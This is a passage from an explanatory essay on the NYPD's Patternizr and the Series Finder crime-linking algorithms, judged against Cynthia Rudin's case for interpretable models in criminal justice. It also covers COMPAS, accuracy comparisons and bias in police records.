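The NYPD began using Patternizr in December 2016 but did not discuss it publicly until 2019, according to Route Fifty's *NYPD's machine-learning software spots crime patterns* (2019). In 2017 the department hired about 100 civilian crime analysts and trained them to use Patternizr every day. In the first half of 2018, analysts and officers ran about 400 crimes a week through it, roughly 30 percent of recorded burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies. Analysts used it to assemble more than 90 possible series a week, which specialist units still had to review.

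In one case, a shoplifter stealing power drills injured an employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr found a robbery in a distant precinct that also involved a drill and a needle. Investigators linked both crimes to two larcenies and arrested a suspect, who pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault. Chohlas-Wood and Levine gave no figures on whether the NYPD solved more crimes overall after introducing Patternizr.

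The NYPD used Series Finder's similarity measures in Patternizr but left out the rest of the algorithm. Some accounts say that Series Finder was "built into" Patternizr, which overstates the link. Wang says more accurately on her Yale web page that Patternizr adopted ideas from her algorithm.

Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Reveals It Has Been Using an Algorithm to Help Spot Crime* makes the opposite mistake by crediting a New York University team that never produced a workable version and leaving out Cambridge. There may have been such a team, or the reporter may have confused it with the one at MIT. Either way, the Patternizr paper cites the Cambridge work repeatedly, and the NYPD's slides, *Detecting Crime Patterns* (Pollock and Levine, 2019), quote the 2013 paper to define a crime pattern.

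According to Wang's page, which includes news from October 2023, the application has been live since 2016. The detailed usage figures are from 2018, so they do not show how much the NYPD relies on it now.

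## How does it fit Rudin's later views on algorithms in criminal justice?

Series Finder meets most of the standard that Rudin later set for algorithms in criminal justice, because an analyst can read its scores and makes the final decision. Patternizr falls short of that standard because its random forests are too complicated for anyone to follow. Both programs were trained on police records and can repeat police mistakes, although the risk is smaller when linking burglaries than when forecasting crime or scoring people.

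### Simple scores for released prisoners

In 2016 Rudin argued for simple models mostly on practical grounds. "They can't trust models they don't understand," she said of the models' users in the Duke University profile. She and her students Jiaming Zeng and Berk Ustun built recidivism scores that estimate the chance that police will rearrest a released prisoner. According to the profile, the scores were as accurate as the alternatives and easier to understand.

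*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a scoring system that grew out of this work. It has five yes-or-no items, and anyone can add up the points by hand. Release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, release at 40 or over subtracts one, and the other three items add points for earlier arrests. With no earlier arrests, someone released at 45 scores −1, which means a 12 percent chance of arrest within three years, and someone released at 22 scores 1, which means a 50 percent chance. The highest possible score, 4, means a 95 percent chance.

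Rudin also said in the 2016 profile that "Computers do not have the same biases that humans do." This is true in the narrow sense that a points system gives the same score to any two people with the same answers. But these scores use past arrests to predict future ones, and police officers decide whom to arrest. Rudin is more guarded on this point in her later articles.

### Why explanations can mislead

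*Stop Explaining*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, remains Rudin's best-known statement against black boxes. Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, it is a mistake to use the usual remedy, which is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and call the imitation an explanation.

Rudin's main objection is that a model that imitates a black box cannot match it perfectly. If it did, nobody would need the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

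Even an imitation that gives the right answers may give them for the wrong reasons. Suppose a secret model predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the available data. An imitation could reproduce many of its predictions with a rule about race. A defendant could then receive the explanation "You will be arrested because you are black," even though the original model never used race.

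Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of heat maps that show which parts of a photograph a neural network used. For one picture of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

### COMPAS and a three-rule alternative

Rudin's main example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compared it with a model that predicts arrest within two years for just three groups:

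- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on records from Broward County, Florida.

A program called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the list that minimizes the share of people misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard in principle, but it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

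The short list is easy to dispute. A defendant can see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record and no arrest for a 30-year-old with three prior offences, and can argue that this is unfair. A judge using COMPAS may not know that the score does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Mistakes are also harder to avoid in a long questionnaire. If each of 130 answers has a 1 percent chance of a data-entry error, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one.

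Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The obstacle here is secrecy, which better technology would not remove.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, showed how secrecy can confuse even a model's critics. (Wang here is Caroline Wang, not Tong Wang of Series Finder.) In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS was racially biased. Part of its evidence was a statistical model in which black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. ProPublica assumed in that model that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, as the documentation from COMPAS's maker implies.

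Rudin and her co-authors tested the assumption by looking at the lowest score at each age. People with those scores mostly had no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all of their scores. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. They fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. If a model gets the effect of age wrong, some of that effect can look like an effect of race, so Rudin and her co-authors concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. They could not confirm their reconstruction, because only the company can see the formula.

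*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Caroline Wang, Han, Patel and colleagues, 2020) went further, stating that ProPublica's findings "were not validated" and citing three critiques, one of them Rudin's own. But the 2018 paper also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. So a score can treat racial groups unequally without using race, and publishing the formula would not change that.

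Rudin and her co-authors replied that experts disagree on how to define fairness, and that several of the definitions are incompatible. Openness is easier to achieve than fairness, and it lets defendants and the public join the argument about what is fair.

### A right to a glass box

In *Stop Explaining*, Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

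She later developed the idea into a legal argument with Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke. Garrett and Rudin (2023) called for a right to interpretable forensic AI, and Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, their term for an interpretable model, extended it to criminal justice generally. They argue that American defendants already have a right to see evidence that could help them and to question the witnesses against them, but that neither right helps much if an expert witness cannot explain how a program reached its result.

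One of their examples is a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA mixtures. The office kept the code secret until a federal judge ordered the office to disclose it in 2016. Experts then found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more lenient, letting judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing without seeing the formula, provided that they received written warnings about its limits.

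Garrett and Rudin want legislation to require interpretable models for most police investigations, whenever the output could help investigate and potentially convict someone. They would allow exceptions if the government showed a compelling need, such as national security, or a large gain in accuracy. They also leave open whether the criminal justice system should use AI at all.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

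The legal argument is much stronger if readable models are as accurate as black boxes. If they are less accurate, a court has to weigh a defendant's rights against better predictions. Rudin believes this conflict rarely arises with data that fit naturally into a table, such as ages and numbers of arrests.

She traces that belief to her work on New York's power grid. In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she said her first attempt, with a black box, was "a disaster" that recommended senseless repairs. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could spot mistakes in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of the black boxes.

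Rudin also has a mathematical argument based on noise, the part of an outcome that the data cannot predict. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on chance events that no database contains. When data are noisy, many different models fit about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. She told Scallan that she and her collaborators had proved results of this kind under "very general conditions". A good simple model is therefore likely but not guaranteed for every task, so testing is still necessary.

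Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), in *From Data to Action*, ran such a test on crime forecasting in Newark, New Jersey. They divided the city into 555 squares with 1,000-foot sides and predicted whether a given type of crime would occur in each square in a given month. The models used police records from 2020 to 2023, along with census figures, weather and the locations of businesses and public places. Three of the models were each limited to ten coefficients, ten scoring items or ten rules. The scoring system, FasterRisk, came from a team that included Rudin.

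The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with a crime above a randomly chosen case without one. A case is one square in one month. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Burglary | Robbery | Theft | Vehicle theft | Assault and homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost (500 decision trees) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
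| Regression, ten coefficients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| FasterRisk, ten scoring items | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SIRUS, ten rules | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Moving average of past crime | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

XGBoost is the clearest black box here, and it never leads the ten-coefficient regression by more than 0.01. The ten-rule model does worse, trailing XGBoost by 0.07 on theft. The explainable boosting machine, which matches or beats XGBoost on every crime, adds up a separate curve for each variable and for some pairs of variables. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana do not count it as fully interpretable because it has too many parts, but Rudin's 2018 article treats additive models as a known interpretable type. By her definition, then, an interpretable model did at least as well as the black box on every crime, though models short enough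 to fit on a card were slightly less accurate.

None of the models was good enough to direct police or social services by itself. If the best one were set to catch half of the cases with an assault or homicide, only about 30 percent of its warnings would be right. The test covered only one city and a task other than linking crimes, so it supports Rudin's general claim more than any claim about Series Finder.

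### Series Finder by Rudin's standard

Rudin says that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. For data in tables she often favours models with very few parts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Series Finder has 13 attribute measures and two weights for each, too many to keep in mind at once.

Series Finder fits better with another type of model that she accepts, one that reasons from similar cases. Her 2018 article describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of stored examples. The network adds up the weighted similarities, and those similarities are the explanation for its answer. Series Finder scores a burglary in much the same way, by comparing it with earlier burglaries one attribute at a time.

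The program also avoids the problem Rudin found with COMPAS and the current charge. An analyst who knows something that isn't in the database, such as that a suspect was in jail on the night of a break-in, can reject the link.

Rudin told Scallan that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in an equally good one, which is another reason not to read too much into Series Finder's general weights.

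Garrett and Rudin also distinguish interpretability from transparency, which means sharing the model so that outsiders can test it. Series Finder does less well on transparency. Rudin's website links to code, but the 2013 papers omit some of the settings, and anyone repeating the tests would need the Cambridge police records.

Garrett and Rudin briefly discuss crime-series detection in the 2024 article, and consider it different from their other examples because "conclusions about individuals cannot be made from the results alone." This limit is sensible, but Rudin and her co-authors did not follow it in 2013, when they inferred an offender's race from the removal of one burglary from a series.

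### Patternizr by the same standard

Patternizr uses random forests, which *Stop Explaining* lists among the complex classifiers that simpler models can often match. A forest of hundreds of trees fits Rudin's description of a function too complicated for a person to comprehend. Chohlas-Wood and Levine published a detailed account of how Patternizr works, so its complexity, not secrecy, makes it a black box.

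They also reported which features mattered most across all the predictions. In Rudin's terms, such a list is a summary of trends, and it does not show why the program linked two particular robberies. An investigator can still read both reports and reject a bad match, which limits the harm, but cannot see why the program ranked a true match fiftieth.

Garrett and Rudin note that New York uses algorithms like Patternizr and that, to their knowledge, no court has ruled on one. They add in a footnote that Patternizr built on the Cambridge algorithm. They do not call Patternizr a black box or criticise it.

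Garrett and Rudin's proposed law would nevertheless seem to cover Patternizr, which helps police to investigate people. At least one of its matches contributed to a case that ended in a guilty plea. Garrett and Rudin reject the defence that facial recognition only produces leads, which the NYPD could also offer for Patternizr. They cite *State v. Arteaga*, a 2023 New Jersey case in which the court reasoned that if a program picks the wrong face, police may build a photo line-up around an innocent person and leave the witness no correct choice. A false link between two robberies could mislead detectives in a similar way, though less directly, because it does not name anyone.

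It is unclear whether New York needs a black box. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks work best on raw material such as images and large bodies of text, and Patternizr does use the text of police reports. But its random forest receives that text as a measure of similarity, alongside measures of distance and time. The final step therefore uses tabular data, and Rudin would expect a readable model to do about as well on it. Under her weaker proposal from 2018, the NYPD would have to build such a model and publish its accuracy, which would settle the question.

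### Readable models and skewed records

A readable model can still reproduce bias in the records it uses. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour, a rule about "more than three prior offences" will count against that group.

Garrett and Rudin accept that data reflecting officials' errors and biases can lead to outputs with the same flaws, and they quote the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's phrase "bias in, bias out". The records are also often incomplete. Among cases that Virginia's sentencing commission examined, 35 percent lacked the defendant's race, and 68 percent of larceny cases lacked the value of the stolen goods.

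They reply that a glass box makes such problems easier to find. A lawyer can see which facts a model used, check them against the file and object to a factor that stands in for race. This works well against mistakes in individual cases and improper factors. It does less about bias in the records, because a formula shows how much prior arrests count but not whether the arrests were fair. Finding that out takes other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims or studies of police stops.

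The objection is strongest against scoring people. Arrest records supply much of the input and also the outcome, so unequal policing can distort both.

Forecasting where crime will occur can create feedback loops, and Garrett and Rudin cite mixed evidence on its effects. One study found that predictive policing deterred some crime but produced marked racial disparities. A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no more racial bias in arrests than when patrols were assigned in the usual way. The Los Angeles police dropped their program in 2020, saying it was not worth the cost.

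Linking burglaries is less prone to this problem. Residents usually report break-ins themselves, so the number of reports depends less on where officers patrol. Series Finder also does not direct patrols, and linking two old reports does not create new ones.

Bias can still enter in other ways. Some victims never call the police, so a burglar who targets them will have fewer crimes on record. The program learned its general weights from series that analysts had noticed, so it may be better at finding similar series than the kinds they tended to miss. If a department later retrained the program on series the program had helped to assemble, its mistakes could become part of the training data.

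Suspect descriptions are the most obvious risk. Witnesses can be wrong about race, and a program that compares descriptions may wrongly link or separate crimes as a result. Series Finder's readable weights would let an analyst see how much a description contributed to a match. Patternizr is a black box, but its design is safer on this point because it leaves out race and gender.
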